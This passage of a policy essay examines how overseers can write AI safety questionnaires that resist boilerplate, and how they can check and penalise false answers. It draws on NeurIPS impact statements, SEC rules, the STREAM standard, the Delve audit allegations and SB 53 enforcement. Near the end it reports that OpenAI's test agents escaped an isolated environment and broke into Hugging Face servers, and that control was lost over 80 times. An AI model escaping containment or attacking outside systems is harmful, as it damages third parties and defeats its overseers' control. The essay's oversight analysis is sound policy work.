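Many compliance tools are much simpler than these graders. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 tools presented as helping developers check whether they comply with the Act. Only two use AI. For the detailed analysis, the researchers entered six invented cases into eight rule-based tools, producing 48 reports. The reports often used uncertain language and repeated legal duties without specifying who should do what. The researchers warn of a "false sense of compliance". Attaching such a report to a vague filing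 would add little specific information. The findings show that software can produce boilerplate without a language model, though they offer little evidence about language models as graders.

Language models need human checks even on a simpler task than judging compliance. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) used a language model to find passages in American filings that describe a company actually using AI. Their share of AI-related passages fell from roughly a quarter in 2017–2022 to about a seventh in 2023–2025. When people audited a sample, the correction raised the estimated share by nearly five percentage points, a large change for a figure of that size. An overseer who published the uncorrected figure would have made companies look considerably vaguer than they were.

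A more realistic test of graders would use documents that a regulator has already examined. *FilingLoop* (2026) does this with filings from companies preparing to sell shares to the public. It uses the SEC's past reviews to test whether AI agents can find problems in a filing and whether the revised version meets the SEC's requests. AI overseers could build a similar test once they have a record of which answers they rejected and what the developers then supplied.

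### When both sides use models

Companies have begun to write for automated readers. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that investors use models to compare filings from different years, and that some companies draft their filings so that the models are more likely to miss or play down bad news. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* (2025) describes using ChatGPT and Gemini to score 80 reports by large American companies on how much they were written for machines.

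If an overseer publishes its grading instructions, an AI developer could run its own copy of the grader and rewrite an answer until it passes. GPT-4o had three attempts at the NeurIPS checklist, but a developer working privately could make thousands. The developer could also tell the model writing the answers to avoid competitors' wording, which would defeat measures of overlap between developers' answers. Keeping the instructions secret would make this harder, but honest developers would then have to guess what the overseer wanted.

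Suppose Larkmoor has done no outside testing of Larkmoor 4 Mini and asks a model to make "Larkmoor tests its models rigorously" more specific. It might get:

> Over three weeks in September, eight outside specialists made 400 attempts to obtain attack code from Larkmoor 4 Mini. Twelve succeeded. We retrained the model, and none of the 12 worked when the specialists tried them again.

This answer would earn the top grade, and its admission of 12 successful attacks makes it sound candid. Companies could always invent such details, but someone had to know what a good answer looked like, and now a language model can supply that knowledge as well as the wording.

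Drafting tools can make a detailed answer much weaker evidence. Suppose half of all developers have used outside testers. Before drafting tools, 80% of those developers described the testing in detail, and 10% of the others falsely did the same. A reader who saw a detailed account could then be 89% confident that the testing had happened. If drafting tools raise those shares to 90% and 60%, the same account should leave the reader only 60% confident, compared with 50% before reading it. These figures are invented, and fear of penalties may keep the share of false accounts far below 60%. But the calculation shows how detail can lose value as evidence even if honest developers write better answers.

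Drafting tools save less effort for a company that wants to give an honest, specific answer than for one that has done little testing. They can cut the time Larkmoor spends finding and summarising its test records, but someone still has to run the tests. Larkmoor still bears the risk that another researcher will contradict its results.

Overseers can also benefit from language models if they use them to compare documents instead of grading prose. Suppose Larkmoor 4 Mini's model card mentions only internal testing. A language model given both the card and Larkmoor's reply to the hospital could point out the contradiction within seconds. The hospital would then have to ask Larkmoor which document was wrong.

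## Writing questions that stock answers cannot satisfy

The hospital would probably have got a better answer from Larkmoor by asking a narrower question. It asked "Do outside specialists test each of your models before release?", which the drafting tool could answer with an old policy and an old example. If it had asked "Who tested Larkmoor 4 Mini, and when?", the tool would have found no match in the store, and an employee would have had to find out.

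An overseer can test a question before sending it by writing the most convincing stock answer to it, one that any developer could give without looking anything up. If that answer contains everything the question asks for, the question needs rewriting.

### One question in three drafts

Suppose the hospital starts with:

> Do you conduct red teaming?

The best stock answer is:

> Yes. We conduct rigorous red-teaming on all our models before release.

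This fails the hospital but not the question, which "Yes" alone would have answered in full. The hospital has no grounds for complaint, so it tries again:

> Describe how you red-teamed your latest model before release, including who did the work and how long it took.

The best stock answer is now longer:

> Internal and external experts red-teamed our latest model over several weeks, covering risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. We addressed their findings before launch.

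A busy reader might grade this as moderate because it names two risks. But "internal and external experts" and "several weeks" would suit almost any large developer, and Larkmoor could still argue that it had covered every part of the question. The hospital also asked only about effort, so even a candid reply could leave out what the testers found. A third draft asks for that:

> What was the most serious problem testers found in Larkmoor 4 Mini before its release? Say who found it and when, how many attempts they made, how many succeeded, what you changed, and what happened when you tested again. Who approved the release? If you think none of the problems was serious, describe the worst one anyway. If you cannot share a detail, say which one and why.

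The best stock answer is:

> Testers found that persistent users could sometimes get the model to give information it should withhold. We retrained the model and strengthened our filters, and our head of safety approved the release.

Nearly every developer of a language model could send this, and it would often be true. But it doesn't give the testers, the date, the number of attempts or the result of the second test. The hospital can return it with a list of what is missing, and doesn't have to argue about whether it is vague. To fill the gaps, someone at Larkmoor has to open the test records:

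> Our own staff tested Larkmoor 4 Mini, without outside specialists. On 14 September, they made 200 attempts to obtain working attack code, and 14 succeeded. After we added a filter, we repeated the attempts and two succeeded. Our head of security approved the release.

The hospital now knows that nobody outside the company tested the model, which is the fact that the drafting tool got wrong.

The drawback of this wording is that developers that test harder will find worse problems, so a hospital that simply chose the supplier with the mildest finding would reward weak testing. Knowing the number of attempts helps to correct for this. A model that fails against a fifth of attacks has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of withstanding ten independent attempts, so "no successes in ten" is less reassuring than "two in 200". The answer still needs checking, because a developer or its drafting tool could invent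 all of these figures.

### The choices behind the wording

The third draft combines several choices that an overseer can make separately for any question.

| Choice | Wording that invites stock text | Wording that resists it |
|---|---|---|
| Open or closed form | "Describe your approach to incidents" | "Did you have a serious incident this year? If so, describe it. If not, how would you have found out?" |
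| General practice or one model | "How do you test your models?" | "How did you test Larkmoor 4 Mini?" |
| Policy or last occurrence | "Can safety staff delay a release?" | "When did they last delay one, and why?" |
| Numbers, dates and roles | "Do you fix serious flaws promptly?" | "How many days did the slowest fix take this year, and who allowed the delay?" |
| Done or planned | "What does your monitoring include?" | "Which of these checks run on this product today? When will the others start?" |
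| Change since last year | "Describe your security controls" | "Which controls have you added, removed or changed since your last answer?" |
| Omissions | "Describe the scope of your testing" | "Which tests on this list did you not run, and why?" |
| Follow-ups | None | "Fourteen attacks succeeded. What did they have in common?" |
| Rotation | The same form every year | A fixed core, plus a few questions from a larger pool |

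Closed questions are quick to answer and easy to compare but give no detail, while open questions allow detail that respondents may not know how to provide. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes a British funding scheme that asked nanoscience researchers to list any environmental, health or societal impacts of their projects. Very few mentioned the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and in interviews they explained that they lacked guidance and felt out of their depth. Following a closed question with a specific open one partly avoids both problems.

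Naming one model in a question stops a company from describing its best practice as if it were universal. But the answer then covers only that model, and a developer may test its flagship model carefully and its cheaper ones hardly at all. A buyer should name the product it is buying. A regulator that can't ask about every model could pick one after the developer has released them all.

A policy describes what should happen, and the last occurrence shows whether it ever has. But the answer "never" is ambiguous. If Larkmoor has never delayed a release, its models may always have passed, or nobody may dare to object. Asking how many releases the safety staff reviewed in the same period makes "never" easier to interpret. The last occurrence can also be unusual, so the overseer needs the policy as well.

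Questions that require numbers and dates make gaps visible. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* similarly urges Anthropic to replace the qualitative thresholds in its safety framework with quantitative ones tied to risk. But some risks have no good measure yet, and a company forced to enter a number may make one up. The form should therefore accept "not measured" if the company gives a reason. Asking for a role, such as head of security, identifies who is responsible without exposing an employee to public blame.

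A questionnaire should have separate boxes for current and planned measures, as Bogen and colleagues recommended for the G7 form, so that respondents can't use "our approach includes" to cover both. Respondents can still promise measures without saying when they will begin, so each plan needs a start date that the overseer can ask about the following year.

Asking a company only what has changed since last year saves everyone work and lets the company legitimately reuse the rest of its text. But staff may approve last year's answer without reading it, so an old mistake survives. A company that reports no change could also give the date someone last checked that the description was still right.

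Questions about omissions help readers who wouldn't notice a missing test. "What did you not test?" is too broad, because nobody can list everything they didn't do, and developers can give the stock reply that no testing can cover every risk. They can answer more easily if the question includes a list of tests that similar developers run and asks which ones they skipped. Some gaps would interest attackers, so the public version of the answers may have to leave them out.

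Follow-ups are the most effective way to deal with a vague answer, but they take an expert's time. On an automated form, if "yes" opens five follow-up boxes and "no" opens none, a tired employee will soon learn to click "no". Both answers should lead to about the same amount of work.

Rotating the questions makes stored answers less useful. Suppose an overseer has a pool of 20 detailed questions and asks five of them, chosen at random, each year. A company with no records for five of the 20 has an 81% chance of being asked at least one of those, so it has a reason to keep records on all 20. With rotation, the overseer can no longer follow each answer from year to year, so the most important questions should stay in the fixed core.

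### What NeurIPS learned from changing its form

In 2020, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS required every paper to include an open-format statement of its broader impact, positive and negative, with no limit on length. The next year, it used a checklist to ask about the effects of research on society.

For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. About 10% opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". The rate was 25% for theory papers and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. This pattern suggests that relevance mattered more than laziness, especially as the organisers had said that very theoretical papers could opt out. The figures are approximate because the researchers found 74 statements too ambiguous to classify easily and counted 45 of them as opt-outs.

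Effort varied widely among the other papers. The median statement had 138 words, while the one in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had 4,337 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. In a survey cited by Ashurst and colleagues, nearly half of authors spent less than an hour on their statement. Some statements closely followed the four bullet points in the conference's template, and others discussed only benefits.

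Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 broader impact statements and found that they varied greatly in specificity. Some authors repeated a stock sentence the conference had suggested in its guidance. Hullman (2024), in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, described many of the statements as "fairly vacuous", with words like privacy and fairness but little engagement with research on them.

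NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021. The organisers, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, wrote in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021) that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. The first checklist covered matters such as limitations, code and negative impacts, and authors did not have to justify their answers. The organisers said that answering "no" was not a ground for rejection, and promised to tell reviewers to reward candour about limitations and harms.

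*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) found that only 32.9% of the 2021 papers discussed their impact on society. In a random sample of 231 of these discussions, 11% proposed a way to reduce a harm and about 2% had put one into practice. Authors commonly blamed hypothetical "malicious" users or pointed out that every paper in the field raised the same concerns.

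The checklist made it quicker for authors to answer, covered more topics and gave them an honest way to say "no", but readers lost written discussion from about two-thirds of papers. The checklist format wasn't the only cause. In the same year, the conference stopped requiring a discussion of impacts and began counting it towards the page limit, which it raised from eight pages to nine. Some of the missing statements would probably have been of the "Not applicable" kind.

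Ethics reviewers, who examined papers that other reviewers had flagged, could use follow-ups to press for more than a stock answer. When one paper stated that its data on monkeys complied with a protocol approved by the local authorities, the ethics reviewer replied that this wasn't enough to justify the work and asked for details. Liu and colleagues read 96 such reviews, covering 50 papers, and found authors willing to adopt at least some of the suggestions in 56 cases. However, most reviews of rejected papers were not public, and the conference checked for the promised changes only in papers it had accepted on condition that they be made.

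Later versions of the checklist ask for more explanation, but stock answers have survived. By 2024, according to the instructions reproduced by Goldberg and colleagues, authors who answered "no" or "not applicable" on societal impact were supposed to explain why. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) justifies its answer on whether the research conforms to the conference's code of ethics with the sentence "Our research complies with the code of ethics." *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on an unrelated subject, gives an almost identical justification. This is largely a result of how the question is written, because an author with nothing unusual to report has little else to write.

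The second paper also answers "no" on whether it discusses both positive and negative impacts, and adds, "We did not address any negative societal impacts." This is candid, but anyone who had read the paper would already know it. The answer leaves out the reason, which the instructions call for and which would have been the useful part.

Conferences sometimes write the boilerplate themselves. According to Hullman, ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, gave authors with little to say a ready-made sentence saying that their work has many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". This saves time for authors whose work carries little risk, but readers can't tell whether an author considered the question and found nothing or pasted the sentence without thinking. ICML did warn authors that the statement would be visible if anyone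 flagged the paper for an ethics review.

### Rules against generic text

Financial regulators have tried to reduce boilerplate by specifying where companies must put it. In August 2020, the SEC (2020) announced new rules on how American public companies describe their business and risks, the first significant revision in more than 30 years. Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Modernize Risk Factor Disclosure Requirements* explains that the SEC wanted to address the "lengthy and generic nature" of the risk sections. Companies whose risk section exceeds 15 pages must now add a summary of at most two pages, and all companies must group their risks under relevant headings.

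The most interesting change in effect requires companies by law to apply a substitution test. They must move risks that could apply to any company into a separate part called "General Risk Factors" (Deloitte and USC Marshall, 2021). Investors can skip that part, and a company that puts a generic risk elsewhere implicitly claims that the risk is specific to it.

The early results were disappointing. Cooley PubCo (2023) reports on a Deloitte and University of Southern California analysis of 439 large companies that filed annual reports between November 2020 and May 2022. Their risk sections grew from an average of about 12 pages to almost 13.5, probably in part because they said much more about climate change. A later analysis in the same series, the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Risk Factors Disclosure Analysis* (2023), also highlights cybersecurity risks from geopolitics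 and remote work.

Page counts are poor evidence of specificity, because a company that replaces "we face cyber risks" with an account of a real attack will write more. They do show that the rules failed to make the sections shorter. The average section was still below the 15 pages that trigger a summary, so many companies could ignore that rule. Court rulings also give companies a reason to write longer and less specific warnings, since American judges have been less likely to find fault with them.

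Britain's FRC relies more on guidance. It asks companies to describe their main risks specifically enough for shareholders to understand why those risks matter to the company. Yet when Jaworski and Sutton graded the British annual reports from 2025 that mentioned AI risk, only about a tenth were substantive. Asking for specific text has clearly not been enough to get it, though the reports might have been worse without the guidance.

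An AI overseer could follow the SEC in having a separate section for standard statements. Larkmoor would put its commitment to "safety at every stage of development" there and use the main answer for facts about its own models. The section would also give small companies an acceptable place for stock text that is true of them.

### Specifying the evidence: STREAM

Reporting standards instead specify exactly what evidence readers need from developers. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed one such standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, with feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

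STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups, covering the threat a test is meant to measure, how the test works, how the testers got the best performance out of the model, the scores, the comparison with people, and the conclusions. A report earns one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it, and nothing otherwise.

The researchers set out to prevent superficial compliance. For example, they ask what experience the question-writers had and whether someone independently reviewed the answers, rather than whether a report describes how a test was developed. They also count only information in the report itself, so a developer that links to a benchmark's original paper for the human scores gets no credit. That rule would exclude many of the answers on the G7 form.

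One criterion covers what a score would mean. For half a point, a developer must say whether the score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. For the full point, it must give and justify the relevant range of scores and say whether it chose the range before running the test. In the researchers' hypothetical example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would rule out expert-level help with laboratory problems, because even science graduates who are new to the field score 60%. A higher score would call for more tests. Following a rule like this would have answered Mowshowitz's question about how high Anthropic's biological results would have to be.

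In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of 23 criteria, but the counts for individual tests were much lower. For any one test, Google DeepMind's report fully or partly met at most five of 19 applicable criteria, and Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23.

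Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When the researchers added scores from human experts, Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

A correct score can mislead readers if the report doesn't explain how the test's design affects it. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology laboratory troubleshooting test with one correct choice per question, which suggests no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires all the correct choices, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method when OpenAI released its report, so OpenAI could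 not have followed it. OpenAI did disclose the answer format but didn't explain that an easier format might hide a difference between the two models.

No report met the remaining seven criteria. None included a sample question, a full account of how testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, or a concrete statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may not have thought of these details or may have withheld them for security or commercial reasons.

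The three reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison shows what developers left out without the list, but it can't show whether the list improves their reporting. STREAM also assesses only the reporting, so a badly designed test could meet every criterion if the developer described it fully, though the reader would then be able to see that the test was bad.

### Objections

Specific questions cost more to answer, which burdens small firms most. McCaslin and colleagues wrote their own sample answers and found that many criteria needed only a few sentences, but they had in mind companies that already run rigorous tests. At the $10,000 per answer assumed for Larkmoor, answering five detailed questions would cost $50,000, about an eighth of the cost of answering all 39 on the first G7 form. An overseer can therefore demand more detail if it asks fewer questions. It could also ask different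 questions of a firm that only uses another company's model, for example whether the firm has read the supplier's test results and what it did in response.

Overseers could also agree on what to ask, so that a developer would have to find each fact only once. Delaney's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes a single standard for reporting the risks of internally used models under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice.

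*Secrecy and security.* A precise account of a successful attack could help someone repeat it. STREAM allows developers to black out dangerous details in a sample question, such as a pathogen's name, as long as readers can still see how difficult the question is. Developers can also give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, which confirms in the public report that it has seen them. This works less well if the confirmation is itself boilerplate ("we reviewed the information and found it satisfactory"), so the independent body should say what it received and what it concluded.

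If three developers are each asked for their most serious finding, their answers will be hard to compare because they will concern different models, tests and dangers. Such answers are more useful for deciding about one product than for ranking suppliers. To rank suppliers, the overseer needs a few questions with fixed definitions, such as how often the same set of attacks succeeds. Companies' reports under international accounting standards suggest that asking for specific facts in a standard format need not make answers less alike.

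Once developers know a question, they will prepare for it, and their answers may become new stock answers. Hullman suggested that machine-learning researchers should cite existing critical work when discussing the impact of their papers, because they may lack the training or incentive to write a good critique themselves. A commenter replied that researchers would copy the same few citations from each other regardless of quality, and that this would be worse than harmless empty text. Hullman was less pessimistic, but the objection applies to AI developers too. After a few years of being asked for their most serious finding, every company might have a modest one ready.

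Published examples make stock answers more likely, because respondents copy them. But with few examples and little guidance, respondents may misunderstand what the overseer wants, as some authors did at NeurIPS in 2020. One compromise is to publish an example about a different subject. An overseer asking about cyberattacks could show a good answer about a failed test of a medical device, so that developers can see the level of detail expected but can't copy the content.

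A prepared answer can still be useful. If Larkmoor knows that every customer will ask for the number of attempts and successes, it may start recording them during testing. If the answers stop varying between models that differ in obvious ways, the overseer should worry and consider changing the question.

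## Checking answers and penalising false ones

Asking for names, dates and figures exposes vague answers, but a company can still invent the details. Suppose Larkmoor tells the hospital that outside specialists made 400 attacks on Larkmoor 4 Mini in September and that 12 succeeded, when in fact only Larkmoor's own staff tested the model. The hospital could find this out in several ways, some taking minutes and others months.

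### Six ways to check one answer

The easiest check is to compare the answer with Larkmoor's other statements, such as the model card. This works best on outdated text, because companies rarely update all their documents at once. It fails if Larkmoor makes the same false claim everywhere, and it catches few vague answers, because they rarely contradict anything.

The hospital can then ask for the record behind the answer, such as the test log or the contract with the specialists. This can expose an empty answer as well as a false one, since a company that did nothing in particular has nothing to send. But a language model can write a plausible log, so the best records are ones that someone outside Larkmoor also holds. If Larkmoor sends an invoice, the hospital can ring the firm that issued it. Even a genuine record can mislead, for example if the company ran five tests and sends only the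 log of the best one.

Interviews take both sides more time, but they can reveal policies that exist only on paper. The hospital could ask the head of the test team which of the 12 successful attacks was hardest to fix. Someone who did the work can usually answer at once, unlike someone who only approved the text. The hospital should choose whom it interviews, because otherwise it may get a well-prepared salesperson.

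Incident reports and whistleblowers can show that a safeguard failed in practice, but an overseer can't get them on demand. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model repository. The broadcaster KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Reading OpenAI's documents would not have shown that its monitoring could miss such a serious incident. A whistleblower can also reveal that a company knew an answer was false, but takes a large personal risk. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for protection. A Larkmoor engineer who notices a false figure would therefore need legal advice before reporting it.

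An independent test can check a claimed result directly. In Larkmoor's invented account, 3% of attacks succeeded before retraining, so the rate for the released model should be no higher. Suppose an outside tester makes 200 new attempts on the released model and 15 succeed. If the true rate were 3%, a result that bad would occur about once in 900 such tests. This is strong evidence that the model is weaker than Larkmoor's answer suggests, but it doesn't prove that Larkmoor lied, because the tester may be better at attacking models. The test also can't establish who examined the model in September.

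An audit is the most expensive check, since it can include all the others. An auditor with access to Larkmoor's internal files could trace the answer back to the drafting tool and find out how many other answers contain the same mistake. They could also find failed tests that Larkmoor left out, which the hospital would not have known to ask about. This takes skilled people weeks or months, so a hospital can hardly commission an audit for one contract and will usually have to rely on one that Larkmoor commissioned.

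### How many answers to check

An overseer can compare documents for every answer, but it will have to limit checks that take more work to a sample. If 10% of answers would fail a check, the chance that 29 random answers all pass is 0.9²⁹, or about 5%, so an overseer that checks 29 answers has about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one.

The number of checks grows quickly as bad answers become rarer.

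| Share of answers that would fail | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance that 29 checks find one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 95% |
| 5% | 59 | 77% |
| 2% | 149 | 44% |
| 1% | 299 | 25% |

Dividing three by the failure rate gives the approximate number of checks needed, which is 150 at a 2% rate. An overseer whose 29 checks find no failures can be fairly confident that fewer than 10% of the answers are bad, but can't rule out 2%. If one of the 29 fails, the true share could be anything from below 1% to about 18%, so a single failure is a reason to check more answers before accusing the company of a pattern.

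The table assumes a large pool of answers and checks that never miss. One company's reply to the first G7 form had only 39 answers. If four of them were bad, 20 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, but if only one was bad, the overseer would need 38 checks for the same chance. Imperfect checks raise the number needed. If 10% of answers are bad and each check catches only half of the bad ones, the overseer needs 59 checks, as if the failure rate were 5%.

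A developer that knows which answers the overseer will check can take care with only those, and the sample then does not show how accurate the rest are. Larkmoor could do this if the overseer always checked the section on testing. Announcing the number of checks may deter false answers, but the overseer should choose which answers to check only after receiving them. It can check the most important answers more often, as long as every answer has some chance of being checked.

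Larkmoor could also remove anything checkable from its answers. An answer like "We test our models rigorously" will never enter the sample if the overseer samples only answers that contain figures, and will always pass if the overseer samples from all answers but counts only proven falsehoods as failures. The overseer should therefore record whether each sampled answer was confirmed, contradicted or impossible to check, and report the uncheckable answers as a finding.

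### When the assurance is boilerplate

Checks on answers can be as generic as the answers themselves. A SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines a company's controls over customer data, is the standard form of assurance for American software suppliers. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, customers often treat receiving one as a reason to stop asking questions.

Delve, an American start-up once valued at $300 million, sold software that helped companies obtain these reports. In March 2026, a group of anonymous former customers accused it of selling fake compliance (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). Their account, which draws on leaked reports and their own use of the product, alleges that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports had nearly identical text, and that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before any independent review. It also alleges that Delve's software offered customers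 ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place.

According to DeepDelver, a Delve customer could publish a page listing its security measures before doing any of the work. The author's company had a page that mentioned a penetration test and data recovery exercises, neither of which had happened. The company also adopted Delve's template policies, knowing they were inaccurate, because its staff had no time to rewrite them. If this account is right, the customer knowingly adopted false boilerplate, and an auditor then endorsed it.

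Delve denied wrongdoing. It attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve scandal*. In a statement, Delve said independent, licensed firms collect the evidence and issue the reports, and it offered customers free repeat audits.

The defence has some force, because a SOC 2 report follows professional standards and two good ones will share a lot of wording. But a template doesn't explain why companies with different systems would have the same risks, or why auditors would test the same number of items at each company. Even before the allegations, an auditor quoted in the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* in effect applied a substitution test to audits, complaining of reports that were "all exactly the same, with a different client logo".

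The case has damaged Delve, but none of the public responses settles whether the main allegations are true. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator dropped the company. Several customers announced that they were moving to competitors. In April, according to a summary of TechCrunch's reporting by the Mexican university UDLAP, Delve said it was removing substandard audit firms from its network, and a co-founder admitted to poor quality but not to fraud, saying that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards.

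The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, says it is investigating anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it does not name. It promises to act against members if it finds that they broke professional standards, lacked a licence or avoided peer review, in which accountants review each other's work. Its notice gives no findings. The AICPA has also changed what it looks for in peer review. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* lists identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures as signs that an auditor has not responded to a client's particular risks. The AICPA can discipline its members, but not a software vendor that isn't an accounting firm.

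Buyers can partly protect themselves. IANS, a security research firm, advises Delve's customers in *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) to get written confirmation that the auditors designed and carried out their own tests. It also advises treating a control as unproven if the auditor wrote the conclusion before testing ended. DeepDelver tells customers to question Delve in writing, because executives used calls to charm customers and avoid answering. A buyer who interviews an auditor should likewise ask for the important answers in writing afterwards.

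### Why fines for falsehood favour vagueness

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation when companies make false statements or fail to follow their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to write nothing definite.

Suppose a regulator asks Larkmoor about outside testing of Larkmoor 4 Mini, and there was none. The company can admit this, write something vague, or invent a test. The fine for inventing a test is $1 million, but the regulator has only a 1% chance of discovering it, so the expected fine is $10,000, compared with zero for a vague answer.

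Suppose the regulator also imposes a duty to be specific, with a $20,000 fine for vague answers. It can recognise vagueness just by reading, so it catches 90% of vague answers and the expected fine is $18,000. The table shows what happens with and without more checking.

| Larkmoor's answer | Fines for falsehood only | Fines for vagueness too | Fines for both, with a 5% chance of discovering a false answer |
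|---|---|---|---|
| "No outsider tested it" | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| "We test rigorously" | $0 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| An invented test | $10,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |

The middle column shows the risk to regulators of requiring specific answers but checking few of them, because inventing a test then costs less than giving a vague answer. Regulators need to check enough answers at random that a false answer costs more than any other choice. In this example, that requires a chance of discovery above 1.8%.

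The table leaves out the effect of answers on sales. Admitting that no outsider tested the model might lose Larkmoor a contract worth far more than any of these fines, so larger penalties or more frequent checks may be necessary. The table also assumes that the regulator never fines an honest company. A rule against vagueness could easily penalise a small firm that misunderstood the question. A regulator could avoid this by returning a vague answer once and fining the company only if the second version is no better. "We did not do this" and "we do not know" must count as specific answers, or a company with nothing to report will have no honest way to comply.

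### Enforcement so far

The first public dispute over SB 53 arose within six weeks of the law taking effect and concerned the wording of a framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that this classification triggered extra protection against deception and sabotage by the model.

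OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the report published with the model. A lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests and expert judgement.

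The Midas Project needed only public documents to make its accusation, so a simple comparison can achieve a lot when a framework commits a company to act under specific conditions. But the dispute also shows that unclear wording can protect a company, whether or not the company intended it. If the framework had stated in advance that both conditions were necessary, the argument would have been about the model's autonomy, and evidence might have resolved it. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

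The Hugging Face attack revealed a different gap. SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, which Nolan describes as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, but an overseer who relied only on compulsory reports might never have learned of it.

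Officials then used stronger powers. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026). California opened a formal investigation the same month and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

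California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its experiments, and that the company broke its own internal policies. If the court agrees, general statements about safety may carry more legal risk than companies have assumed.

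The complaint also alleges that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Even a legal order, it seems, may produce text that the company had already published. But the state also reports that OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a kind of figure that voluntary questionnaires seldom obtain.

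These are one side's allegations, and no court has tested them yet. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The company points to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack and says it has cooperated with the attorney general. Nobody appears to have paid a fine under SB 53 yet, so companies don't yet know how strictly California will interpret their frameworks.

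### Trust but verify

California's policy is to let developers choose their own safety practices and then check what they report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, called this approach "trust but verify". SB 53 has done more to give developers that choice than to check their reports. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that without outside verification the state will probably enforce the law only in egregious cases. California's response to the Hugging Face attack fits that prediction in one respect, since the state sued only after a victim had noticed the damage.

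In the Carnegie report of November 2026, a guide to making the approach work, Singer and colleagues defend its basic logic. They argue that developers have most of the expertise, and that a government may lock in bad rules if it writes detailed ones too early but act too late if it waits. Requiring companies to disclose evidence and giving public bodies the power to verify it should, they say, produce the information needed to write later rules. They want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

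These proposals address the right weakness, because a regulator without its own testers can do little more than compare documents. Their success will depend partly on how officials choose which incident reports to pursue.

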